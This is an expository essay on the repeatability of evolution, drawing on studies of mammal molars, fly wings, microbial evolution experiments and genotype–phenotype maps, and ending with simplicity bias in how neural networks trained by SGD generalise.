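Halliday and Goswami tested the model on 132 genera of living and extinct mammals. In 86 of them, or 65%, the second molar was intermediate in size, as predicted. This is a fairly weak test, because a third of genera would pass if the order of sizes were random. On average, the second molar made up 34.6% of total molar size, close to one third but significantly above it. The exceptions were also skewed, with the second molar largest in 39 genera and smallest in only seven.

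Human teeth follow the rule on each side of the first molar but not across it. Evans, Daly and colleagues, in *A simple rule governs the evolution and development of hominin tooth size*, included the two milk teeth that develop in front of the molars. They found that average size in modern humans rises steadily from the first milk tooth to the first molar and then falls towards the third molar. They used the rule to predict that the second milk tooth of the early hominin *Ardipithecus ramidus*, which nobody had yet found, would have an average area of 73 mm².

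Other groups depart further from the model. *Variation in Molar Size and Proportions in the Hominid Lineage* found that about half of the hominid species it analysed fell outside the predicted range, usually because the second molar was the largest. According to *Bat teeth illuminate the diversification of mammalian tooth classes*, the premolars and molars of one group of bats develop through two independent cascades. With this many exceptions, the cascade looks like a bias that some lineages have overcome rather than a constraint on mammals in general.

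### Forty million years of fly wings

Fruit fly wings allow a more precise comparison between the variation that mutation supplies and the changes that evolution has made. In *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) used the positions of 12 points where the veins meet, recorded on more than 50,000 wings, to describe each wing by its size and 20 independent aspects of its shape.

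For many directions of shape change, the researchers compared how much variance new mutations add in *Drosophila melanogaster* with how fast species in the fruit fly family have diverged. On logarithmic scales, mutational variance explained 92% of the differences in divergence rate, with a slope of 1.02. This means that species have diverged about ten times as fast in directions where mutation produces ten times as much variance.

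This predicts how widely species spread along each direction, but not which way a particular species moves. Two lineages could both change mostly in the position of the same vein but move it opposite ways.

Wings evolve far too slowly for a shortage of mutations to explain the match. Mutation adds as much variance in 187 generations as evolution has produced in an average million years. Even random drift without selection would have made the species diverge more than 10,000 times as fast as they did.

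Houle and colleagues considered two explanations for both the match and the slow pace. The first is that most mutations that alter the wing may have harmful side effects elsewhere in the body, so only a small share are usable. This would preserve the match only if that share were similar for every aspect of wing shape, which they find implausible. The second is that past selection may have shaped development so that mutations now produce mostly the kinds of change that selection has often favoured or tolerated.

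### Did bias steer evolution, or did selection shape the bias?

Researchers can measure developmental bias without waiting for mutations by comparing a fly's left and right wings. Both wings have the same genes and environment, so the differences between them come from chance events during development. *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* found that these differences in a species of sepsid fly predict much of the pattern of mutational variance in fruit flies, although the two families separated about 64 million years ago.

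Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, extended the comparison to more than 900 species and 185 million years. Divergence correlated with mutational variance at 0.89 and with left–right differences at 0.87. They also looked for harmful side effects in 71 genetic lines of the sepsid fly and found that wing shape was unrelated to survival, growth and reproduction, though they note that the experiment could have missed subtle effects.

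Rohner and Berger suggest that selection shaped both the bias and the long-term divergence, perhaps by favouring wings whose shape suits their size. But the fit between shape and size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation with mutational variance was still 0.82 after they removed the changes in shape that accompany changes in size.

A later experiment makes harmful side effects more plausible again. In *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, Brändén and De Lisle (2026) measured the reproductive success of 1,806 fruit flies that competed for mates. Flies with unusual wing shapes had fewer offspring, and the effect was about ten times as strong in males as in females. The earlier test had not measured males' success in competition. Wing shape probably matters little for flying in a laboratory vial, so Brändén and De Lisle think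 the genes behind unusual wings reduce fitness in other ways.

Selection of this strength could explain why wings changed so little, but only if drift is strong. The best match to the real divergence required an effective population size of about 140, meaning as much drift as in an ideal population of 140 breeding flies, but some estimates for *D. melanogaster* exceed a million. Selection was also strongest against the most variable aspects of shape, so it can't explain why they vary most. Brändén and De Lisle consider development a more likely cause of that pattern.

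*Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) shows that selection on a single trait could produce the match. In Cai's simulations, selection acted only on wing size, but each mutation affected both size and shape, in the pattern measured in fruit flies. Populations diverged most in the aspects of shape that mutation altered most. Strong selection on size also slowed the divergence of shape about a hundredfold, well short of the 10,000-fold slowdown in nature, although Cai expects stronger selection to slow it more.

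The simulations assume a stable mutational pattern and don't show how it arose. The bias could be steering evolution now even if selection created it long ago, but its origin still matters for prediction. Rohner and Berger point out that if selection created the bias, the speed of future adaptation will depend partly on whether new selection pressures resemble the old ones.

### More requirements, fewer mechanisms

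The fly studies compare the supply of variation with its outcome. In *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026) instead ask how many different mechanisms can produce the same outcome. In their model, a new organ evolves through changes in how strongly its cells express regulators, which are genes that control the activity of other genes.

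Let X be the list of expression levels, z the list of trait values that selection favours, and C a table of the effect that one unit of each regulator has on each trait. An expression pattern produces the favoured phenotype if

CX = z.

With two regulators and one trait, the condition might be X₁ + X₂ = 2. All expression levels on the line between (2, 0) and (0, 2) satisfy it, including (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5), so two lineages can evolve the same trait value with quite different expression. If selection also acts on a second trait, which requires X₁ − X₂ = 0, only (1, 1) meets both conditions. Lineages that evolve this phenotype must then also have the same expression pattern.

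Each independent requirement removes one dimension from the set of solutions. With 50 regulators and d selected traits, about 50 − d dimensions remain if a solution exists. Selection on ten traits leaves 40 dimensions in which lineages can differ without affecting those traits. With 45 traits, five dimensions remain, and with 50 there is generally at most one solution.

Jiang and colleagues simulated 20 lineages with 50 regulators, all starting from the same expression pattern. As they increased the number of selected traits, the differences between the evolved lineages first grew and then shrank. The differences probably grew at first because selecting for more traits moved the lineages further from their common ancestor while there were still many solutions. As the number of selected traits increased further, the lineages moved even further from the ancestor but ended up closer to each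 other.

In a second set of simulations, the lineages drifted apart before selection began. When selection acted on few traits, much of this earlier divergence remained. When it acted on many, the lineages converged on similar expression patterns, so the starting point had less influence on the mechanism. But average final fitness generally fell as the number of selected traits rose, especially above 20. Fewer mechanisms can produce a phenotype with many selected traits, but lineages are also less likely to achieve it fully in the time available.

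All of this assumes that C is fixed, but mutations in the DNA sequences that regulators bind can change what a regulator does in a particular tissue. In the two-trait example, suppose regulator 1 becomes twice as effective on both traits in one lineage. The conditions are then 2X₁ + X₂ = 2 and 2X₁ − X₂ = 0, and the solution moves from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1). A different expression pattern now produces the same phenotype.

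If every entry in C can change, there are 50 expression levels and 50 × d effects to adjust, but still only d requirements to meet. For 50 traits, that leaves 2,500 free dimensions, compared with none when C is fixed. When Jiang and colleagues let C evolve, lineages under many requirements differed more in expression and reached higher fitness. They still became more alike as the number of traits rose from intermediate to high, perhaps because mutations had explored only a little of the extra freedom. Gene duplication could also loosen the limit by adding regulators.

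Jiang and colleagues apply the model to deep homology, in which distantly related animals use related genes to build organs that evolved separately. The eyes of vertebrates, insects and squid are a classic example. The model shows that selection for a complex function could produce similar gene expression even if the animals' common ancestor had no simpler structure of the kind biologists often use to explain deep homology.

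Ancestry still has an influence, though, because the simulated lineages share the same 50 regulators, and in the version with the strongest convergence those regulators also keep the same effects. For that version to apply to animals that separated more than 500 million years ago, they would have had to inherit both the genes and much of what the genes do.

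## When evolution is rerun, what repeats?

Researchers can rerun evolution directly with microbes. They can start any number of identical populations from one cell, or thaw old samples and let them evolve again. In these experiments, populations usually reach similar fitness through different mutations, though sometimes their fitness diverges or the same mutations recur.

### Twelve populations from one clone

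In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. According to *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount 2011), every day the laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply 100-fold and use up the glucose. The strain can't exchange DNA, so each population depends only on its own mutations. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations.

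The populations had passed 65,000 generations when Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, reviewed the results. How alike they are depends on the level of comparison:

| Level | What the populations share | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Score | All are much fitter than the ancestor, and most are about equally fit | Small differences in fitness persist |
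| Function | All grow faster on glucose, have larger cells and have lost the ability to use the sugar ribose | Growth on other nutrients varies widely |
| Mechanism | Many of the same genes have mutated | Each population has its own set of mutations, and half evolved much higher mutation rates |
| Exact configuration | Very little | Mutations in the same gene are rarely at the same position |

All twelve populations gained fitness quickly at first and then more slowly. Blount and colleagues think the populations may be climbing different peaks, because they still differ in fitness. The populations could also be climbing at different speeds, particularly since their mutation rates differ.

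At 50,000 generations, the populations shared few mutations but had remarkably similar levels of activity across their genes, according to *The landscape of transcriptional and translational changes over 22 years*. This is partly because some mutations affect regulators, which control many other genes. Different mutations in a regulator can change the activity of the same genes in the same way.

The populations resemble each other most in the environment where they evolved. Blount reports that after 2,000 generations, the populations' fitness gains varied a hundred times as much on maltose and lactose as on glucose. Selection had acted on growth on glucose, and the effects on other sugars were by-products of whichever mutations had spread.

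### The population that grew on citrate

The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Shortly before generation 31,500, bacteria that could do so appeared in one population. After these bacteria got better at using citrate, the population grew several-fold. None of the other eleven populations has evolved the ability.

The trait may have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any population. Or earlier mutations in this population might have made the trait easier to evolve. If the first explanation were right, bacteria from early samples should evolve the trait about as often as bacteria from later ones.

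Blount and colleagues restarted the population from clones frozen at 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability to use citrate evolved again only in replays that began with clones from generation 20,000 or later. In the largest tests, they found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among 9 trillion cells descended from clones of the first 15,000 generations. If each ancestral cell had an independent chance of becoming a citrate user, that chance was probably below one in 2.8 trillion. Even the later clones produced citrate users very rarely, so the earlier mutations made the trait more likely but not inevitable.

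Genome sequences revealed how the trait arose. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present. An accidental duplication placed a copy next to a stretch of DNA that switches genes on in oxygen. The first cells to use citrate grew poorly on it, but further copies of the new arrangement improved growth.

A later study, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018), examined why the ability to use citrate took so long to evolve and evolved only once. According to Blount and colleagues' summary of the findings, using citrate would have slightly benefited the ancestor, but any such mutant would have lost to bacteria with much more beneficial mutations for growth on glucose. Some of those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations, some apparently connected with growth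 on acetate, a waste product, made it slightly beneficial again. By then, large improvements on glucose had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

The trait is less rare under other conditions. Other researchers have since obtained citrate-using *E. coli* through prolonged, intense selection for that ability, with the same kinds of mutations. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, cite their own group's mutants in a continuing dispute over what the trait implies about contingency. I don't think these mutants undermine the replays, because strong selection for citrate use removes the competition from better glucose users, which was much of the obstacle in Lenski's flasks. But they do show that the trait's rarity depends on that environment and is not a general property of *E. coli*.

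The citrate trait also shows that repeatability doesn't account for how much each outcome matters. Eleven of the twelve populations can't grow on citrate, so 55 of the 66 possible pairs agree, and the estimated repeatability is 0.83. The estimate is high because most populations failed to evolve the trait. It doesn't measure the trait's effects on the one population that did, whose food supply, size and later evolution all changed.

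### Starting from different places

In an early experiment on the effect of history, Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations at generation 2,000 and founded three new populations from each. The new populations evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose instead of glucose. Their fitness on maltose varied greatly at first but soon converged.

Earlier mutations sometimes have a stronger effect on later evolution. In another of Lenski's populations, two lineages competed early on, and the less fit one eventually won. Woods and colleagues replayed the contest from frozen clones and found that the less fit lineage was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. The cause was epistasis between two genes. The initially fitter lineage had a mutation in one gene that reduced the benefit of a later mutation in the other.

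Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies on 17 species. They conclude that selection usually moves populations in a similar direction, but is less able to make them converge the longer they have been apart, especially in different environments.

*Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (N’Guessan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to much more distantly related organisms. The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes. The researchers founded 15 populations of fission yeast from one strain and kept them for 10,000 generations in the same conditions as an earlier experiment on budding yeast. Five populations were lost to contamination and pipetting errors, leaving ten.

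All ten populations became fitter. In 19 genes, mutations took over in at least two populations. Most of these genes help the cell respond to a shortage of oxygen, and the cells probably ran short because they grew in lidded, unshaken wells. In the budding yeast populations, mutations had repeatedly occurred in other genes, including ones for mating and for making adenine, a component of DNA.

In fission yeast, changes in gene activity repeated most clearly. The most common one altered how the cells process carbon and made them less dependent on oxygen. Wild fission yeasts and related species have evolved similar changes. Researchers looking only for shared mutations would have missed much of this repetition.

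The experiment provides good evidence that the same medium can lead two species to different genes, but it can't show which part of their history is responsible. Unlike fission yeast, for example, budding yeast can survive without its mitochondrial DNA. It also descends from an ancestor that duplicated its whole genome, which may have left it with more genes it can lose without much harm. Even diminishing returns did not hold between the species, because fission yeast started with lower fitness in this environment but gained less.

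### Whole genomes that evolved twice

Exact repetition is more likely in viruses with small genomes. φX174, which infects *E. coli*, has a genome of only about 5,300 letters. In *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment*, Bons, Chabas and colleagues (2026) divided a stock of this virus among four lines and used a robot to move 2% of each line to fresh bacteria every 26 minutes, for 412 generations. They did not deliberately select for anything.

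Most sequencing methods read a genome in fragments, which makes it hard to tell which mutations occurred together. Bons and colleagues read each genome whole, several times, and kept only genotypes that appeared more than three times. This left 80,886 genomes with 884 different genotypes. Most of the new genotypes were unique to one line, but 26 evolved in more than one. These 26 had one to five mutations that their closest relative in the original stock lacked.

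Contamination between lines would also produce shared mutations, so the researchers placed wells of uninfected bacteria between the lines and restarted from a stored sample if the virus spread into those wells. The shared mutations also appeared in genotypes that mostly differed between lines, which contamination would not explain. To test whether coincidence could explain the shared mutations, they randomly redistributed the mutations 10,000 times. Under neutral evolution, combinations of more than two mutations would be unlikely to appear in more than one line, but the real lines shared combinations of up to five. Selection therefore probably favoured some combinations, and the excess of shared combinations suggests that their mutations were more beneficial together than separately.

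None of the 26 genotypes became the most common in a line where it evolved. This matters a great deal for repeatability, because two lines can share a genotype that most of their viruses lack. If a genotype makes up 1% of each line, and one virus is drawn at random from each, the chance that both have that genotype is 0.01², or one in 10,000. The experiment shows that the same complete genotype can evolve in separate populations, but not that it comes to dominate them.

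The stock also contained 53 genotypes at the start, so a line needed only a few new mutations to match another. In a genome this short, a large population produces many combinations of a few mutations. Two species of yeast have longer genomes and would need more than a few mutations to match.

### Repetition from existing variants

Evolution can be much more repeatable when it doesn't depend on new mutations. Sexually reproducing populations usually already contain many variants of each gene, called standing variation, and selection can change how common these variants are.

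In *Beyond Fixation*, Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) used laboratory populations of fruit flies that had reproduced either early, on a 10-day cycle, or late, on a 28-day cycle, for hundreds of generations. They switched ten populations from each cycle to the other. Within about 50 generations in one direction and 140 in the other, the flies' death rates at each age matched those of populations that had long followed the new cycle.

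The genomes changed just as consistently. Of about 1.39 million variable positions in the DNA, some 600,000 changed differently under the two regimes, mostly in opposite directions. By the end, the switched populations did not differ significantly from the long-established ones at any position. Selection targeted far fewer than 600,000 positions, since neighbouring stretches of DNA are inherited together and a neutral variant can become more common along with a useful one nearby.

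The early-reproducing flies could change back even though many of their variants seemed to have disappeared, so the researchers sequenced one of these populations about eight times as deeply. They found a second variant, at an average frequency of 1.6%, at 24,004 positions that had appeared to have only one. Arnold and colleagues suggest that selection had preserved such variants because they help at one stage of life and harm at another.

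This is repetition at the level of individual DNA letters, which almost never occurred in Lenski's bacteria. But the fly populations inherited the same variants from a common stock, while each bacterial population had to produce its own mutations. The fly experiment can therefore show how reliably selection sorts a given set of variants, but not whether separate populations would produce the same ones.

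Stickleback fish are a similar case in nature. As Blount describes, marine sticklebacks colonised many lakes after the last ice age and repeatedly lost much of their bony armour there. Many of the lake populations have the same ancestral variant of the gene *eda*. Chaturvedi, Digumarthi and Setia (2025), in *Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation*, discuss the idea that interbreeding carries freshwater variants back to the sea, where they remain available when fish colonise the next lake. The same variant can then spread in many lakes even though the mutation happened only once.

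### Repetition in nature

Evolution can repeat a change in a protein's function without repeating the amino acid changes that cause it. In 2016, Natarajan and colleagues compared haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, from 56 kinds of birds that live at different altitudes. High-altitude birds had repeatedly evolved haemoglobin that binds oxygen more strongly, but seldom through the same amino acid changes at important positions. Experiments with reconstructed ancestral proteins showed that the effects of these changes depended on the rest of the protein, so a change that helped one species might not have helped another.

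HIV allows more closely matched reruns because researchers can start infections with nearly the same virus. In *Parallel HIV-1 fitness landscapes shape viral dynamics in humans and macaques*, Shimagaki, Lynch and Barton (2025) studied two people with HIV and 13 macaques. The macaques carried a hybrid virus whose outer protein came from the virus that first infected one of the two people. They estimated each mutation's effect on fitness from how its frequency changed over time, accounting for the other mutations that rose or fell with it.

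The estimated effects of mutations were very similar in humans and macaques. In both, many of the most beneficial mutations were reversions, which change an amino acid back to the one most common in that subtype of HIV. Reversions were 18 to 20 times as common as expected among these mutations in the two people, and 14 to 18 times as common in the macaques. The estimates assume that the effects of mutations simply add up, so they could miss epistasis of the kind seen in the haemoglobin experiments.

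Although selection was similar, the number of macaques in which a mutation appeared was only weakly related to its estimated benefit. Harmful mutations rarely appeared in many animals, but neutral ones often did. HIV mutates so rapidly that a neutral mutation can arise in several hosts by chance. Finding the same mutation repeatedly is therefore not enough to show that selection favoured it.

### Does repetition decline with distance?

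Chaturvedi and colleagues report that separate lineages adapt through the same genes less often the longer ago they diverged. Close relatives are more likely to share standing variation. Their genes are also more likely to interact in the same way, so a mutation in one of these genes is more likely to have the same effect in both lineages.

Repeatability also depends on how many genes affect a trait. Lineages tend to use the same variants if only a few with large effects are available, but not if hundreds of variants each contribute a little. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish using the same gene from using the same variant of it, and note that few studies measure whether lineages use the same variant.

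Island lizards fit the idea that closely related lineages repeat more. *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico separately evolved similar body types suited to similar ways of life. Day geckos, which are more distant relatives, spread across islands in the Indian Ocean under apparently similar conditions but evolved a different range of forms. Blount cautions that small differences between the islands could also be responsible. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, are even more distantly related. Both dig insect larvae out of dead wood, but they evolved different tools for it because birds have no fingers to adapt and primates have no beak.

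This pattern does not always hold. Pearless and Freed (2024), in *Unravelling the factors of evolutionary repeatability*, report that many studies have found parallel evolution in strains with varying degrees of genetic difference, with no clear link to how closely related the strains are. They suggest that the particular gene under selection may matter more than the rest of the genome. For example, an antibiotic that attacks a protein nearly identical in all bacteria could favour the same mutation in distant relatives.

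### Why population size matters

In a small population, beneficial mutations are so rare that the first one to survive usually takes over before a better one arises, so separate populations acquire different mutations. A larger population often contains several beneficial mutations at once, in different individuals. If the organisms don't exchange DNA, these mutations can't combine, and their carriers compete until one lineage displaces the others. This competition, called clonal interference, favours the mutation with the largest benefit, so it should make evolution more repeatable.

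In *Population size mediates the contribution of high-rate and large-benefit mutations* (2022), Schenk, Zwart and colleagues evolved 72 small populations of *E. coli* and 24 populations 100 times as large for about 500 generations, raising the dose of the antibiotic cefotaxime as resistance increased. Pairs of evolved bacteria shared on average 34% of their mutated genes but only 11% of their exact mutations. Both percentages were higher in the large populations.

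Small and large populations acquired similar numbers of mutations but different types. The researchers used simulations to estimate how often each type of beneficial mutation arises and how much it helps. Multiplying those rates by the population sizes gives the supply in each generation:

| Type of mutation | Average benefit | New beneficial mutations per generation, small population | Large population |
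|---|---|---|---|
| Single-letter change | 0.41 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Small insertion or deletion | 0.25 | 0.4 | 36 |
| Large deletion or duplication | 0.14 | 14 | 1,420 |

A small population gets a beneficial single-letter change only about once in 23 generations, and by then large deletions and duplications have often started to spread. In a large population, several such single-letter changes arise every generation, and they usually outcompete the deletions and duplications because they are more beneficial. The large populations therefore shared more single-letter changes, while the small populations shared more large deletions and duplications. Evolution in small populations can be quite repeatable if one type of mutation is common enough.

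Many small populations deleted the gene for an enzyme that barely breaks down cefotaxime, so they could no longer improve the enzyme, as large populations more often did. Resistance rose about 7,000-fold in the large populations and 150-fold in the small ones. The large populations faced higher doses because they adapted faster, but within each group, dose did not explain which types of mutation occurred.

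### Why bigger is not always more predictable

In still larger populations, some individuals acquire two mutations at once, which can make outcomes less repeatable. Suppose mutation A raises fitness by 0.01 and mutation B by 0.02, while C and D are each harmful alone but together raise fitness more than B does. Only one of A, B and the pair CD can take over the population.

| Population size | What happens | Repeatability |
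|---|---|---|
| Small | A takes over in a third of runs and B in the rest | 0.56 |
| Medium | B always outcompetes A | 1 |
| Large | CD arises in time to win in half of runs, and B wins in the rest | 0.50 |
| Enormous | CD always arises in time and wins | 1 |

Szendro, Franke and colleagues (2013), in *Predictability of evolution depends nonmonotonically on population size*, found this rise and fall in predictability in simulations. They used the landscape of eight fungal mutations that Franke and colleagues had studied, and measured unpredictability as entropy, which is 0 if all runs agree and increases as they spread over more outcomes. As populations grew, entropy fell and then rose, both for the routes they took and the end points they reached.

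The supply of single mutations is proportional to Nµ and that of double mutations to Nµ², where N is the population size and µ the mutation rate. If µ is one in 100,000, Nµ reaches 1 at a population of 100,000 and Nµ² at ten billion. Evolution should be most predictable somewhere between those sizes. *Optimal population size allows maximum predictability of evolution* (2013), which reports the simulations, explains that very large populations become less predictable because beneficial combinations of mutations outnumber beneficial single mutations. Eight mutations, for instance, form 28 possible pairs.

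An experiment with existing mutants partly supports this. In *Mutation supply and the repeatability of selection for antibiotic resistance*, van Dijk, Hwang and colleagues (2017) made random changes to the gene for the enzyme that Weinreich and colleagues had studied. They prepared collections of 100 to 100,000 copies, averaging 1.5 mutations each, and exposed bacteria carrying them to four doses of cefotaxime. When they counted only mutations already known to have large effects, the outcome was less repeatable in the large collections, which sometimes contained rare copies with several mutations and especially high resistance. When they counted all mutations, they found no clear trend.

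Other conditions can produce the opposite pattern. In *Divergent evolution peaks under intermediate population bottlenecks during bacterial experimental evolution*, Vogwill, Phillips and colleagues (2016) evolved hundreds of populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with an antibiotic, varying how many cells they transferred to fresh medium. The genes behind resistance varied most among populations when they transferred an intermediate number of cells. When they transferred many, highly beneficial mutations outcompeted the others. Van Dijk and colleagues explain that populations started from few cells died out unless they had a highly beneficial mutation that let them grow back fast enough after each transfer.

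Measured repeatability also depends on whether such extinctions count as an outcome. If half the populations die out and all the survivors have the same mutation, repeatability is 1 among the survivors but 0.5 when extinctions are included.

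## Does the outcome with the most genotypes or weight settings win?

Some phenotypes can be produced by millions of times as many genotypes as others, and some of the functions a neural network can compute can be produced by far more weight settings than others. Researchers in both fields have argued that these differences can determine the outcome, so that a run of evolution or training tends to end with the phenotype or function that can arise in the most ways, even if a better one exists. Separate runs could then reach the same phenotype or function with different sequences or weights.

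### The arrival of the frequent

A phenotype's frequency is the share of all genotypes that produce it. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, worked out how long a population takes to discover a phenotype of a given frequency. Take N individuals, each with a genotype of L letters, and let each letter mutate with probability μ per generation. Let φ be the chance that a mutation produces the new phenotype, averaged over the neutral network where the population lives. The population then produces about NLμφ individuals with the new phenotype per generation, and the chance that it produces none in T generations is about exp(−NLμφT). This chance falls to one half when

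T = ln 2 / (NLμφ).

To a first approximation, φ equals the new phenotype's frequency, so a phenotype that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to appear.

Suppose a population produces one mutant per generation. Phenotype A has a frequency of 10⁻³ and raises fitness by 1%, while phenotype B has a frequency of 10⁻⁸ and raises it by 10%. The median time to first appearance is 693 generations for A and 69 million for B. A new mutant with a small fitness gain s escapes dying out by chance with a probability of about 2s, so A needs about 50,000 generations on average to take over. The chance that B has appeared by then is about one in 2,000.

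The formula for mutation bias gives A a 99.99% chance of taking over first, so the repeatability of the phenotype is 0.9998. B's gain would have to be 100,000 times A's for both to have an equal chance, but the formula holds only for gains far smaller than that.

An abundant RNA shape is repeatable because many sequences fold into it, but this also makes the exact sequence very hard to repeat. There are about 1.1 × 10¹² RNA sequences of 20 letters, so about a billion of them fold into a shape with a frequency of 10⁻³.

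Schaper and Louis tested their formula on the RNA map. Sequences of 20 letters fold into 11,219 shapes, and the simulated populations started from one of the most common. The most frequent alternatives typically appeared within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes next to the starting network had not appeared. Schaper and Louis estimate that it would take over 10¹³ generations for all of them to appear.

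They then let two fitter shapes compete in 12-letter RNA. Mutations from the starting network produced one of them about 45 times as often as the other. The more frequent shape was much more likely to take over, even when the other was much fitter. No single mutation led from one shape to the other, so they were separate peaks.

Frequency predicts the outcome imperfectly. No single mutation connected the 20-letter starting network to 2,580 of the shapes, including some that are common overall. At higher mutation rates, the rarer of the two competing shapes appeared more often, which gave selection more chances to favour it. Even after A has won, B will eventually appear, and may take over, if it is accessible from A's neutral network and the environment stays the same for long enough.

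### Why common phenotypes tend to be simple

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that one can often predict which phenotypes are frequent from how simple they are. For many maps from inputs to outputs, the probability P(x) that a random input produces output x obeys

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b).

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, so researchers approximate it, for example by measuring how short a compression program can make a description of x.

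Johnston and colleagues illustrate the idea with monkeys at keyboards. A monkey typing at random on M keys has a 1/M^1000 chance of producing the 1,000-digit string 0101…01. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the chance rises to 1/M^21, because a 21-character instruction can print "01" 500 times. Genotypes resemble programs because folding or development turns them into phenotypes. A symmetric phenotype repeats the same parts, so it takes fewer instructions to specify and leaves more of the genotype free to vary.

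If a is 1 and b is 0, a phenotype with a complexity of 10 bits can have a frequency of up to about 10⁻³, like A in the example. One with a complexity of 27 bits can't exceed about 10⁻⁸, like B. The formula gives only an upper limit, so complex phenotypes must be rare, but simple ones can be rare too.

Many proteins work as complexes of several units that stick together. Johnston and colleagues examined 34,287 known complexes and measured each one's complexity by the number of different contact surfaces needed to assemble it. Among complexes of six units, the most frequent arrangements were simple and highly symmetric.

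Selection for symmetry could also produce this pattern, so the researchers simulated a case without such selection. In their model, genomes encode square tiles that assemble into shapes, and selection favours shapes made of 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, all equally fit. The 17 most symmetric make up about a millionth of them but evolved in about 30% of the runs. Each shape evolved about as often as random genomes produced it.

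The model shows that bias in the supply of variation is enough to produce a strong preference for symmetry. It can't show how much selection contributed to the symmetry of real protein complexes, where being symmetric may be advantageous.

The RNA evidence is more direct because it compares individual shapes. A database of natural RNA contained 40,554 functional sequences of 30 letters, which folded into only 17,603 of about three million possible shapes. The correlation between a shape's frequency in the database and its frequency among random sequences was 0.71. For RNA of 100 letters, sorted into broader classes of shape, it was 0.92.

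Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak for traits that depend on many genes and for which populations already contain plenty of variation. The bias is harder to test in body shapes than in molecules. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) reports simplicity bias in biomorphs, branching figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins created as a simple model of development, but notes that data on real development are much scarcer.

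### From weights to functions

The counterpart of the genotype–phenotype map in a neural network is the parameter–function map, which assigns to every weight setting the function that the network computes with it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used it to compare stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a much cruder procedure: draw random weights, keep them if the network gets every training example right, and otherwise draw again. The chance that this procedure ends with a function f is

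P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data)

if f fits all the training examples, and 0 if it doesn't. P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f, and P(data) is the total probability of all functions that fit. If two functions fit and random weights produce the first 1,000 times as often, the procedure also finds it 1,000 times as often. This is Bayesian inference with P(f) as the prior probability, which explains the title's question.

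The researchers used SGD to train a million networks, each from new random weights, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained each network until it classified all 10,000 training images correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 other images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if all 100 labels matched. About 10³⁰ sets of 100 labels are possible.

Random weights would practically never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers instead drew a million functions from a mathematical approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total probability in both this sample and the SGD runs. The 913 functions that appeared in both accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. Other datasets, network designs and variants of SGD gave similar results.

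Mingard and colleagues conclude that trained networks do well on new examples mainly because of the parameter–function map, not because of a special property of SGD. This is strong evidence for these networks, but the two methods' probabilities for a function typically agreed only to within a factor of ten. That is close on a scale of 10³⁰, but a tenfold difference in a function's probability changes its contribution to repeatability a hundredfold, from 0.09 at a probability of 0.3 to 0.0009 at 0.03.

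Using few test images also makes exact agreement more likely. Mistakes on different images were roughly independent, so if two networks had a 20% chance of giving identical answers to 100 images, their chance of doing so on 1,000 similar images would be about 0.2¹⁰, or one in ten million. They would still agree on the great majority of individual images.

### What happens when the bias is weaker?

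If the bias towards simple functions explains the success of trained networks, weakening it should make them perform worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They first described the experiments in a 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*. Their networks learned Boolean functions, which assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions (about 3 × 10³⁸). After training on 64 of the strings, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) still fit the training data.

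Most of these functions are complex, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. A learner that picks one of the fitting functions at random therefore does no better than chance on the other 64 strings. In a standard network, the probability that random weights produce a particular function of complexity K falls roughly as 2^−K. The two effects cancel, so random weights produce simple and complex functions about equally often.

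The researchers weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. At eight times the usual spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Yet after training, these networks usually computed functions more complex than the target, and they made many more mistakes than networks with the usual spread when the target was simple. Both kinds of network did poorly when the target was very complex.

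Having the most weight settings does not guarantee that an outcome will be common. A simple function can have far more weight settings than any one complex function and still rarely be the outcome, because there are so many complex functions.

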